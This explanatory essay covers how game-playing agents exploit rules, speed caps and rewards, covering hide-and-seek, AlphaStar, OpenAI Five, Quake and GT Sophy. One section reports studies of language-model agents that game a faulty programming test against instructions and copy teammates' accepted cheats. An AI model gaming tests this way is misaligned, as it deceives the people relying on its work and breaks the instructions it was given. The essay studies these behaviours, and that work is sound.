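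The comparison is reasonably good evidence about tool use. Hide-and-seek agents learned to build shelters without being told that box positions mattered, while the count-based agents interacted with boxes much more when researchers had picked out those positions for them. Even then, the count-based agents moved objects around in what OpenAI describes as a seemingly undirected way.

Baker and colleagues' comparison of competing and curious agents provides very little evidence about exploits, because they measured how far agents and boxes moved, and an agent can move a box a long way without exploiting anything. They also changed the setup by starting everything in one quarter of the arena, so that the curious agents would have somewhere to explore. When they prepared curious agents for five separate tests, they removed the ramps for four of them, which made surfing impossible.

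The curious agents also had no fort to get into and no hiders to see, and they were rewarded only for novelty. A physics glitch that threw a box somewhere unusual would earn them a curiosity bonus, so they might even be better than competing agents at discovering glitches. Baker and colleagues did not count such events. A fairer test of whether competition makes agents more likely to find loopholes would have used seekers with their normal reward and hiders that did not learn.

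### Rivals and teammates among language models

Language models are easier to test this way because researchers can add a rival to the instructions without training anything. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compares ordinary debates between models with debates in which a prompt makes them compete. The competitive prompt made the models more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive, whereas the ordinary debates contained only a little boasting. *MemeEconomy* (2026) compares the ethical choices of models acting alone with their choices in a tournament. The failures seen in single models also appeared under competition, which sometimes made one of them worse: choosing a bad option without acknowledging the problem. Two models that behaved well won the tournament.

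These studies do compare models with and without competition, but they measure manners and ethics. A model can become ruder or greedier without discovering anything about its environment. In the games with planted loopholes, where discovery was possible, changing the description of the opponent had little effect. Roth and colleagues' full results don't isolate the effect of having an opponent, because the games and loopholes also differed. Their twelve models read a hidden solution in 12.7 percent of single-player sequences and exploited a bug in 34.8 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for reading an opponent's instructions.

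The largest recent experiments on cheating among groups of agents involve teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions told agents not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing code to suit it.

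Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a single sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than to being in a team. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record without it.

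Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Part of this difference came from the cheat being marked as accepted. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 percent. But in another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Since every honest solution failed the faulty test, agents probably also cheated because the record showed them code that passed.

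Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

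This is strong evidence of imitation, at least for the OpenAI models and this kind of task. It is not evidence about self-play, because the models' parameters never changed, no agent gained from another's failure, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. Imitation can spread a loophole without making agents more likely to find new ones. Tactics spread differently in hide-and-seek, where all the agents shared one set of parameters, so an update that improved one seeker's surfing improved every seeker's.

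One sentence about acceptance raised the cheating rate from about 6 percent to 44 percent. If the competitive and non-competitive versions of an experiment differ by even one line of instructions, that line, rather than competition, could produce the whole effect.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would train agents in one simulator, with the same planted loopholes, and change only the opponent. A simplified hide-and-seek would be suitable. The seekers would always start from the same kind of random network and receive the same reward, and they would face one of four types of hider:

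| Hiders | What the seekers train against |
|---|---|
| Frozen early | Hiders that can only run away |
| Frozen late | Hiders that build forts and lock the ramps |
| Replayed | Hiders saved from another self-play run, in the order in which they developed |
| Learning | Hiders that adapt to these particular seekers |

If seekers found more loopholes against late frozen hiders than early ones, that would support the idea that blocked routes matter. If they found no more against learning hiders than against late frozen ones, the hiders' continued improvement would add nothing to a good obstacle. In self-play, hiders normally improve over time and also respond to the seekers they face. Replayed hiders improve without responding, so a difference between replayed and learning hiders would show that the response matters.

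Some of the planted loopholes should take one or two unusual actions and others a long chain, as surfing does, because Roth and colleagues found that models used a loophole less often when it was harder to reach. The hiders should be able to block some of the loopholes but not others. Those they can block might appear early and then vanish, while the rest should remain in use.

Roth and colleagues' method of detection would work well here too. They give each loophole a function that takes the current observation and action and returns 1 if the agent has used the loophole and 0 otherwise. For surfing, the function could return 1 whenever a seeker moves while gripping a box that it is standing on. The agents would never see the result, and it would not affect their reward. The method's main weakness is its assumption that the environment has no other loopholes. A physics simulator probably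 does, so someone would still need to watch a sample of games for exploits that nobody planted.

The amount of training is hard to match because self-play trains hiders as well as seekers. With equal total computing, the seekers in self-play would get less practice than seekers facing frozen hiders, and with equal practice for the seekers, self-play would use more computing. Reporting both comparisons would be best. The two teams should also have separate networks, because with a shared network the seekers in self-play could benefit from what the hiders learn about moving boxes, which is not an effect of competition.

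The experimenters should record when each run first uses a loophole and how often it uses it later. At the end, all the seekers should play against the same new set of hiders, including some that never learned to block anything. Otherwise, seekers that had learned to surf on boxes but always found them locked would look as if they had never learned to surf.

Each training run counts as one observation, even if it contains millions of games, because a discovery affects all the later games in that run. Baker and colleagues plot three runs of their main experiment. Even if an exploit appears in all three, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 37 percent. If 30 percent of runs with late frozen hiders and 70 percent of runs with learning hiders found a given loophole, the experiment would need a little over 20 runs of each type for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the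 speed of the 2019 experiments, 20 runs of each of the four types, continued for 380 million episodes, would take nearly 11 months if run one after another. An experiment with a smaller arena and shorter games would need much less computation, and would still work as long as the hiders could block the ordinary ways of winning.

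## Speed and camera limits in AlphaStar

Designers sometimes know about an unwanted way to win before training starts. In StarCraft II, software can give commands faster and more precisely than any human, so DeepMind capped how often AlphaStar could act. AlphaStar then won its first ten games against professional players, and many viewers thought it had still won by speed.

### Why speed can replace strategy

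In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. The game runs in real time, so a player directing a battle is neglecting everything else. Players call managing the economy "macro" and controlling individual units in a fight "micro". They usually measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that good micro often lets a player win a fight with the smaller or weaker army.

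Suppose a player has ten units that each fire once a second for 10 points of damage, and every enemy unit has 20 points of health left. If all ten fire at the same enemy, they kill one enemy a second and waste 80 of their 100 points of damage. If they fire in pairs at different enemies, they kill five a second. But the player must select each pair and give it a target, which takes ten actions in one second, or 600 actions per minute (APM). A player who can keep this up depends much less on a good plan or a well-chosen army.

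AlphaStar seems to have made this kind of trade. It relied heavily on Stalkers, basic ranged units that can teleport short distances. Another unit, the Immortal, normally beats them, but in one game AlphaStar attacked with three groups of Stalkers at once and gradually destroyed all of its opponent's Immortals. Irpan (2019), a machine learning researcher who used to follow professional StarCraft, suspected that building so many Stalkers might only work with superhuman micro.

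Speed alone is not enough, though. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) note in the main AlphaStar paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that some earlier programs made tens of thousands of actions per minute and still could not beat strong amateurs.

Human players can't move their hands fast enough to control thirty units separately, so the game needs no rule against it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that StarCraft's designers built the game around such limits, and that removing them changes the game. For software, researchers have to write a cap on speed into the interface. This cap is part of specifying the task, just as the reward is. AlphaStar's basic reward depended only on who won, so if the cap was too loose, training would favour winning by speed as much as winning by strategy.

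### The first matches

AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate recorded human games and then trained against a league of other agents. In December 2018 it beat two professionals in secret matches, which DeepMind later announced in *AlphaStar* (2019). It won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and, a week later, 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Both sides always played Protoss, one of the game's three races, on the same map. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays a different race.

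In these games AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for enemies that its own units could not see. It received a list of all visible units, with each one's position, damage and other attributes. A human sees only one screen of the map in detail, plus a small overview, and has to spend time and actions looking around. AlphaStar also specified units and coordinates directly in its orders, so it could not misclick.

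MaNa sent in Dark Templar, which a human can see only as a faint shimmer. As soon as they came into range, AlphaStar started building units that detect them. Irpan doubts that a human could have reacted so quickly.

DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019. On the same day, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He kept threatening its base with a small force in a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept sending its army back to defend.

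Korzekwa thinks the main causes of this loss were the camera and a lack of training. The new version seemed worse than the earlier ones at handling events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. The agents that played TLO had about as much training as the new version, and they lost 94 percent of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But AlphaStar may have had this weakness all along, and MaNa may have needed a few games to find it. One game is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

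DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won the first ten games through better decisions, not through its click rate, reactions or view of the map. In internal games, a version with a camera became almost as strong as one without. This is some evidence that the camera mattered little, but the opponents in those games were other AlphaStar agents, which may not have tried to overload its attention as MaNa did. The comparison also doesn't show whether click rate mattered, because only the interface changed.

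In the developers' Reddit question session, MaNa said that the games he lost had contained few crucial decisions and that AlphaStar had won them through its mechanics, meaning its control of units.

### How the first cap allowed bursts

The developers also explained the cap in the Reddit session. They had based it on human statistics, and it consisted of four limits. The software ignored any actions beyond them.

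| Period | Limit in APM | Actions allowed in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The shortest period is five seconds, so an agent could take all 50 actions in one second, a rate of 3,000 APM, and then wait for four. The other limits would allow it to do this every ten seconds, for an average of 300 APM, since that makes at most two bursts in 15 seconds, three in 30 and six in a minute.

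In practice AlphaStar was probably a little slower than this. The game updates about 22 times a second, so if the program takes at most one action per update, 50 actions take just over two seconds, which is still about 1,300 APM.

Under the longer limits, an agent benefits from saving its actions. An agent that acts five times a second throughout the game uses all 300 of its actions every minute, so it cannot speed up when a fight starts. If it instead acts twice a second while building its base, it uses only 90 actions in 45 seconds and can then act 100 times in a 15-second fight. AlphaStar could learn to do this because every action included a choice of how long to wait before the next one. Agents with actions to spare in important fights would win more often, and training would reinforce the waiting.

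DeepMind's announcement emphasised that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of how he used his keyboard, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Irpan reports that viewers saw bursts of 900 and 1,500 APM on the game's own counter. AlphaStar may still have stayed within its cap of 600, because the game counts some commands more than once, while the cap applied to actions in the program's own interface.

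Boing Boing reported another explanation of the high limits from a critic named Pietikäinen, who guessed that DeepMind had loosened the cap to make up for wasted clicks. Human players often click unnecessarily, and AlphaStar had learned to play by imitating them. If it could not unlearn the habit, a tight cap would have left it with too few useful actions. The developers confirmed on Reddit that AlphaStar made many redundant clicks and that early agents with very low caps did not micro at all, but they said they had based the limits on human statistics.

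### Measuring speed in combat

Korzekwa's article for the research group AI Impacts is the most careful attempt to find out whether AlphaStar was faster than people when it mattered. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's highest rate over five seconds was 495 actions per minute. MaNa's was 615, but he reached it early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, while choosing targets, moving units and using their special abilities.

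Players can also reach a very high APM with little effort. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, one of the best players in the world, averaged 600 APM. About a third of those actions came from holding down a key that repeated the same production order.

To find out how fast people are in combat, Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, collected 51 recordings of their tournament games, and analyzed 15 of them. A StarCraft recording is a list of commands, so software can calculate the APM for every five seconds. Korzekwa noted each player's three highest APM peaks and checked whether the player was mainly fighting at the time, then measured two to four more periods of combat for each player. The results for AlphaStar come from its five games against MaNa in December.

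| Five-second rates | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' common peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals' typical peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | Just under 500 |

Some professionals reached higher peak APM in combat, but those peaks included repeated clicks or orders to buildings. Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 APM without such actions. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six, apparently without wasted clicks. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won.

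Korzekwa acknowledges that the figures are rough. Players on Reddit may have missed some of the fastest professionals. Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, had to judge by eye what counted as combat. The software sometimes placed events a few seconds too early or too late, which matters a lot when the periods last only five seconds. The five-second length is also somewhat arbitrary, and a shorter period would show higher peaks for everyone.

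Even so, these errors would have to be large to remove the gap between typical human peaks of 200 to 350 and AlphaStar's 500. Measuring how much the gap contributed to the result is harder and would have required replaying the match with a slower AlphaStar.

### The Grandmaster version

DeepMind did slow AlphaStar down, but it changed much else at the same time. The new version used a camera, could play all three races and trained for 44 days. From July 2019, DeepMind tested it anonymously on the game's European server, against people who had agreed to face it but did not know when they were playing it. The final version reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active players.

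The new cap allowed 22 agent actions in any five seconds. The old one allowed 50, but the two numbers are probably in different units. According to a footnote in DeepMind's October announcement, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action could select some units, choose an ability and give it a target. The game counts this as up to three actions, so 22 agent actions could appear as 66, or 792 APM. In the earlier example of ten units firing in pairs, AlphaStar would need five agent actions, while a human would need at least ten commands.

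The developers had said that the first cap counted actions the way PySC2 does. PySC2 is DeepMind's public software for connecting programs to StarCraft II, and it usually treats selecting units and giving them an order as separate actions. If AlphaStar's actions worked like that in 2018, the first cap of 50 actions allowed 25 complete orders, hardly more than the new cap of 22. If AlphaStar could already select units and give them an order in one action, the new cap was less than half the old one.

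Other evidence suggests that AlphaStar really did become slower. Vinyals and colleagues state that the December version was less restricted in how often it could act. In the new version, moving the camera also used up an action, although the game's APM counter doesn't include camera movements. Korzekwa looked briefly at recordings of games that people believed they had played against the new version and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of which occurred in combat.

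Vinyals and colleagues also compared AlphaStar with human players on the server in effective actions per minute, an in-game measure that leaves out commands with no effect.

| Race | AlphaStar's average | Humans' average | AlphaStar's maximum | Humans' maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 571 | 873 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 587 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 823 | 4,166 |

AlphaStar's maximum was well below the humans' for every race. But a rate of 4,166 is far beyond what anyone could reach by pressing separate keys. It probably comes from holding down a key to produce many units, and such orders count as effective. The table also does not separate combat from the rest of the game, which was the problem with the comparison in January, so it cannot show whether AlphaStar was still faster than people in a fight. The new cap had no limit for periods shorter than five seconds,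 so AlphaStar could in principle use all 22 actions in about one second.

AlphaStar's camera also differed from a human player's. AlphaStar could see some information about enemy units only when they were on its screen, and it could build only at locations on its screen. But it could select any set of its units anywhere on the map. It could also target places outside its screen more accurately than a person can, though it aimed less accurately within the screen. Vinyals and colleagues believe that it made little use of its remaining advantages because it had learned from human games.

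A separate test compared the two interfaces using networks trained only to imitate people. The network without a camera won 96 percent of its games against the strongest standard version of the game's built-in AI, and the one with a camera won 87 percent. This suggests that seeing the whole map helped, though the effect may differ after reinforcement learning or against people.

TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits, found the new version's control excellent but not superhuman, and thought playing against it felt very fair. He had lost to the first version, so he is well placed to judge, but he is also one of the paper's authors. MaNa thought the limits made the games compelling and said he could still see some of AlphaStar's weaknesses. Korzekwa describes several odd mistakes by suspected AlphaStar accounts, such as trapping their own units behind their buildings and sticking to a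 strategy that was not working.

### What a cap is for

People who argue about whether AlphaStar's cap was tight enough often want it to serve different purposes. A cap can make a match fair to the human player, make the result a better measure of strategic skill, or encourage the program to learn a richer style of play. The best cap for one of these purposes may work poorly for another.

Most of the complaints in 2019 were about fairness. Irpan thinks DeepMind made viewers an implicit promise by telling them that AlphaStar acted within human limits. The statement about its average actions per minute (APM) was true, but viewers took it to mean that AlphaStar would always stay within human ability, and then saw it do things a human couldn't. Irpan claims nobody would have minded if AlphaStar had used thousands of APM from the start and DeepMind had not called it human-like. For a fair match,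 the APM cap should reflect what people can do in each part of the game, including combat.

However, Vinyals and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness between humans and computers in real time. A cap on actions doesn't account for aiming errors, tiredness or the time it takes to read a screen, and it is not obvious where to stop adding limits. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum, made this point under a copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Even if AlphaStar had to move a virtual mouse, one could still complain that human eyes cannot take in the whole screen at once. The commenter also argued that AlphaStar was exploiting the same skills that separate professionals from amateurs, and that nobody slows down a fast human player to give the opponent a better chance.

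Korzekwa is more interested in measuring strategic skill. We already know that computers are fast, so a win is more informative if it comes from better decisions. For this purpose, the cap does not have to resemble human speed, and a lower one may be better. At least one professional won with a combat peak of 215 APM, so an agent that wins below that rate has probably not won by acting faster.

AlphaStar may still have won by acting more precisely, because 215 perfectly aimed actions are worth more than 215 human ones. An agent that acts slowly can also consider its next action faster than a human can. Speed is also hard to separate from strategy. Irpan notes that micro consists of many quick decisions about when to attack or retreat, based on where both armies are and which has the better units. The best strategy also depends on how fast a player is. Building mostly Stalkers may be a mistake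 for MaNa but the right choice for a player who can control three groups of them at once. Under a very low cap on action rate, matches would measure strategic skill in a slower game, where different strategies are best.

Limiting an agent's speed could lead to richer play, because an agent that can win through micro has little reason to learn anything else. Irpan suggested adding a per-second limit to see whether AlphaStar would find new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues did not publish a test of that, but they trained agents with looser and tighter versions of the 22-action cap. They rated each agent on an Elo scale, using 11,000 games against a set of other agents.

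| Cap, compared with AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap made almost no difference, and raising or removing it made the agents worse. A looser cap still allows everything a tighter one does, so the best possible policy cannot be weaker, and the decline must come from what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining their micro instead of learning a variety of strategies.

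This is a plausible explanation, but the experiment measured how strong the agents were, not how varied their play was. It also used a single map, only Protoss agents and less training than the full system. With more training, the faster agents might have caught up. The low rating at 10 percent shows that a cap can also be too tight, and the early agents that did not micro at all were clearly missing part of the game.

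Another way to get varied play is to reward an agent for following human strategies, as DeepMind sometimes did when training AlphaStar, using a strategy from a randomly chosen human game. In the same set of experiments, adding these strategies raised an agent's rating from 1,400 to 1,540, about as much as adding the cap did (from 1,392 to 1,540).

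## Reaction time, special rules and sportsmanship in other game-playing agents

Actions per minute matter in StarCraft II because a player commands many units. In Dota 2 each player mainly controls one character, called a hero, and reaction time is the more important physical limit. Two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, earn gold to buy items, and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by self-play, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019.

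OpenAI slowed the program's reactions and changed some of the game's rules. One rule change seems to have affected how the program played much more than the slower reactions did.

### How OpenAI Five saw the game

OpenAI Five received the state of the game as a list of numbers rather than as images from a screen. The numbers came through a programming interface that Valve, the game's developer, provides for bots. The version that OpenAI (2018) described in June of that year read about 20,000 numbers at a time, including the positions and health of units. The interface gave no information about parts of the map the team could not see. OpenAI estimated that using images would have required thousands of graphics processors just to draw them.

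OpenAI's Dota 2 bot had access to roughly the same information as a human player, but it received all of it at once, while a person has to move the view around and click on things. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* points out that it could also calculate the exact range of its attacks. Early versions, however, received no data about areas under bombardment, which humans can see on the screen. The bot still learned to move its heroes out of these areas, because it could detect their falling health, but it did not learn to avoid entering them.

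Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five observed and acted on every fourth frame, so it made 7.5 decisions per second, or about 20,000 in a 45-minute game. This limited it to 450 actions per minute, though it averaged only 150 to 170. Because its decisions were evenly spaced, OpenAI Five could not save up actions for a fight, as AlphaStar could under its first action cap.

### From 80 to 217 milliseconds

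In June 2018 OpenAI gave the program's average reaction time as 80 milliseconds. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, explained the calculation to The Register. When something happens in the game, the program's next observation may be zero, one, two or three frames away, which is 1.5 frames on average. The program can respond one frame after that, and a frame lasts about 33 milliseconds:

(1.5 + 1) × 33 = 82.5 ms

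The following month, OpenAI announced that it had increased the reaction time to 200 milliseconds, much closer to human level. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an average of 217 milliseconds for the final system and explain where it comes from. The game no longer waited for the network to choose an action. It ran on for another four frames, and the action took effect at the next observation. The total delay was therefore five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of

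(1.5 + 1 + 4) × 33.3 ≈ 217 ms

Four frames last 133 milliseconds, which is roughly the difference between the June and July figures, so this was probably the change that OpenAI announced. The delay also let OpenAI use its computers more efficiently during training, because the game and the network could run at the same time.

OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the slower reactions changed how the program played, and attributed the program's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes, but its announcement includes no measurements. A match between equally trained versions with and without the delay would have been a better test. OpenAI had expected reaction time to matter most in one-on-one games, where its earlier bot reacted in 67 milliseconds.

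Human reaction time is also hard to define. Berner and colleagues cite 250 milliseconds from laboratory tests, but they think people are probably slower during a game of Dota. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) suggests that a player deciding when to cast an important spell may take a second or two. OpenAI Five's delay was the same however complicated the situation. In comments collected by gwern on a discussion forum, Mike Cook said that the program had human-like reactions but could read the entire visible game within its reaction time.

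This may be why the program still struck people as impossibly fast. In August 2018, after the change to 200 milliseconds, it played a team of mostly former professionals. One of them, MoonMeander, was about to kill a hero when the hero received a healing item and used it immediately. He told PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that no human could have done it. Irpan thought the reactions in the 2019 match against the world champions looked more believable, and wondered whether OpenAI had added a delay. But the published reaction times, 200 and 217 milliseconds, are almost the same, so either the program was using its speed differently or viewers' impressions are a poor guide to reaction time.

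### Five invulnerable couriers

The item that saved the hero had arrived by courier, a flying unit that carries purchases from the shop. In the standard game in 2018, the five players on a team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. In OpenAI's early matches, every hero on both teams had its own courier, and couriers could not be killed.

The courier rule was mainly a matter of convenience. OpenAI listed it among the restrictions for parts of the game it had not yet integrated. Hand-written rules controlled OpenAI Five's couriers, so its network had never learned to protect one. The Game Haus (2019), an esports site, gives a different but compatible reason, which is that the rule stopped humans from attacking something the AI did not directly control.

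Invulnerable couriers also created a loophole, because a player could fly one over enemy territory as a scout or use it to block attacks meant for a hero. OpenAI's rules for the August match banned both tricks. The ban mainly affected the humans, since the program's network did not control its couriers.

The rule also had a larger effect that was harder to foresee: it made constant attack a much better strategy than it would be in the ordinary game. A hero with low health normally has to leave the fight and heal. If this takes a minute and happens every four minutes, the hero spends a quarter of the game away from the front. A hero with its own courier can receive healing items where it stands and keep attacking. Self-play then strengthens this strategy.

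According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), this is how OpenAI Five acquired its "signature high-pressure playstyle". Merlini, one of the August opponents, told PC Gamer that his team had not expected so many attacks deep in its territory, and that he had faced one almost as soon as the game began.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison between agents trained with one courier and with five, so we don't know how much of the aggression came from the couriers. Some of it may have come from the reward, which included points for gold, kills and damage to buildings as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues also report that the agents initially preferred to move as a group of five and fight anyone in the way. The researchers saw this as a trap because it brought quick rewards but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. To discourage it, they assigned heroes to particular areas during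 training and penalised them for leaving, but a later test suggested that the penalty made little difference.

The program used the couriers as intended and did not exploit a bug. But the designers had changed the game, and the program learned a strategy suited to the changed version.

### What else was different at The International

Many Dota players felt that games with five couriers were not real Dota, and OpenAI dropped the rule for The International, the game's annual championship, in August 2018. OpenAI Five lost both of its games there, first to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian professional team, and then to a group of Chinese stars.

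The program had had little time to adjust. Berner and colleagues date the switch to one courier to 18 August, four days before the first game. The training run had started on 30 June and completed 91,471 iterations by 26 August, but only 7,039 of them, less than 8 percent, came after the switch. The Wire's *Dota Redux* observed that the heroes kept playing as if items could reach them anywhere, but in gwern's collection of comments, Cook thought the program had become less aggressive. Both could be right if it was attacking less than before but still too much for a team with one courier.

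OpenAI did not think the courier change caused OpenAI Five to lose, and the system's match record gives this view some support.

| Match | Opponent | Couriers per team | Choice of heroes | OpenAI Five's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Mostly former professionals | Five | Draft | Won 2 |
| 5 August 2018 | Same team | Five | Audience chose OpenAI Five's | Lost 1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | Five | Draft | Won 1, lost 2 |
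| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and Chinese stars | One | Set in advance | Lost 2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | One | Set in advance for 2 games, draft for 1 | Won 3 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | One | Draft | Won 2 |

Team Secret, one of the strongest teams in the world, beat OpenAI Five twice while the bots still had five couriers. The opponents at The International were also much better than the former professionals the bots had beaten earlier that month.

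The choice of heroes also affected the results. In a draft, the two teams take turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI Five was very good at this. OpenAI (2018) reports that after the drafts on 5 August, the program estimated its chances of winning at 95 percent in the first game and 76 percent in the second. For the third game, the audience deliberately gave it bad heroes. It estimated its chances at 2.9 percent, and it lost. All three games had the same courier rule. At The International, a third party supplied the heroes, so the program lost its usual advantage from drafting.

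OpenAI made several other changes that week. It moved to a new version of Dota 2, with new items and abilities, on 17 August. The next day, along with the courier change, it removed what Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations. They do not explain the term, but it suggests that the program had been receiving information it should not have had. In the last few days, the team also repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of experience alters the network, in the hope of a sudden improvement. Berner and colleagues later included this episode in a list of "bloopers".

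The effect of the couriers can't be isolated, because there were only two games and so much else had changed. The couriers may have contributed to the losses but probably weren't the main reason. OpenAI Five later beat Team Lithium under the ordinary courier rule, including two wins with the selection of heroes from The International. But by then it had trained for another six weeks, which would have improved the rest of its play too. OpenAI (2019) credits the victory over OG to eight times as much training computation as before The International.

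OpenAI Five may have kept habits from the early rules that weakened its play. After the win over OG, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch, using only the final version of the game and the training system. It needed about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and beat it in more than 98 percent of their games. The new agent had never played with five couriers, but it had also started with the full-sized network and better training settings, so its success is only weak evidence that the old habits mattered.

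OpenAI also excluded items that create illusions, which are copies of a hero that a player can control. The human players in August learned that OpenAI considered illusions too hard on them, because the program might control several units perfectly. Berner and colleagues instead say they wanted to avoid the technical work of supporting multiple units. Either way, Merlini thought the restriction helped the program, since it never had to work out which enemies were real.

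### Delayed agents in Capture the Flag

DeepMind tested the effect of reaction time more directly in a version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. Two teams try to capture each other's flags, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting point. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents by having them play with and against one another. The agents saw images from their own viewpoint and acted through a simulated gamepad, so they did not have OpenAI Five's overview.

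The agents were still faster and more accurate than people. By one measure, they responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 percent of their tags hit, compared with 48 percent of humans'. People were better at long range, perhaps because they had a sharper picture and finer control. Long-range tags made up 17 percent of human tags but only 0.5 percent of the agents'.

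The researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often, but still more often than people did. This was a demanding test because the agents had learned their strategy with better aim.

Jaderberg and colleagues then trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, as they describe in *Capture the Flag* (2019). If this delay simply adds to the earlier reaction time, the total is 525 milliseconds, only slightly faster than the 559 measured in humans. People still won few games against the delayed agents:

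| Human players | Games won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Testers looking for weaknesses | 30% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Intermediate players | 12% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as humans did, so they were not winning through more tags. In the earlier study, two professional games testers won 25 percent of their games against agents without the delay, even after 12 hours of practice. The conditions may have differed, but 25 and 30 percent are close enough to suggest that the delay weakened the agents only slightly.

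This is better evidence than OpenAI's remark about reflexes because it includes results against people after training with a known delay. It shows that these agents did not need fast reactions to win, though agents in other games might. It does not show that these agents would have learned the same strategies without the delay.

### Turning sportsmanship into a reward

Some unwanted ways of winning depend on how a player treats opponents. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent Sony developed for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport. The game simulates details such as tyre friction and air resistance, and GT Sophy mastered these quickly. It often took corners by dropping a wheel onto the grass and skidding, a move that one human driver thought she might manage once in a hundred attempts.

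Penalties were a bigger problem for GT Sophy. In top-level races, human stewards watch for dangerous driving and can penalise the driver at fault. GT Sophy was faster than any of the leading players it raced in July 2021, but it lost that first set of races, and penalties were a major reason. It won the second set in large part because it had learned to avoid penalties.

The stewards' rules are hard to turn into a number. Some contact is normal in racing, and *Fast and Daring Wins the Race* describes the line between a harmless bump and one that gains an unfair advantage as thin and subjective. A simple approach, as Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line* explains, is to deduct points whenever the agent is involved in a collision, but someone has to choose how many points.

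*Fast and Daring Wins the Race* describes the difficulty of setting a collision penalty in GT Sophy's training, where drivers became timid if the penalty was too high and dangerous if it was too low. Suppose that overtaking is worth 10 points to an agent and carries a 20 percent risk of collision. If the penalty is 60 points per collision, the expected penalty for each attempt is 12 points, so the agent learns to stay behind the car in front. If the penalty is 40 points, the expected penalty is 8 points, so the agent tries to overtake every time and hits another car in one attempt out of five.

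Adjusting the size of the penalty may not be enough, because a penalty for every collision ignores who was at fault. An agent penalised for being hit from behind has a reason to keep away from other cars, and an aggressive rival could exploit this by driving at it. GT Sophy's developers therefore also penalised situations in which stewards would usually blame the driver, such as running into the back of another car. In the example, if the agent would be at fault in only a quarter of its collisions, applying the 60-point penalty only to those gives an expected penalty of 3. Overtaking is then worthwhile again, and the agent can do even better by learning to avoid the collisions it would cause.

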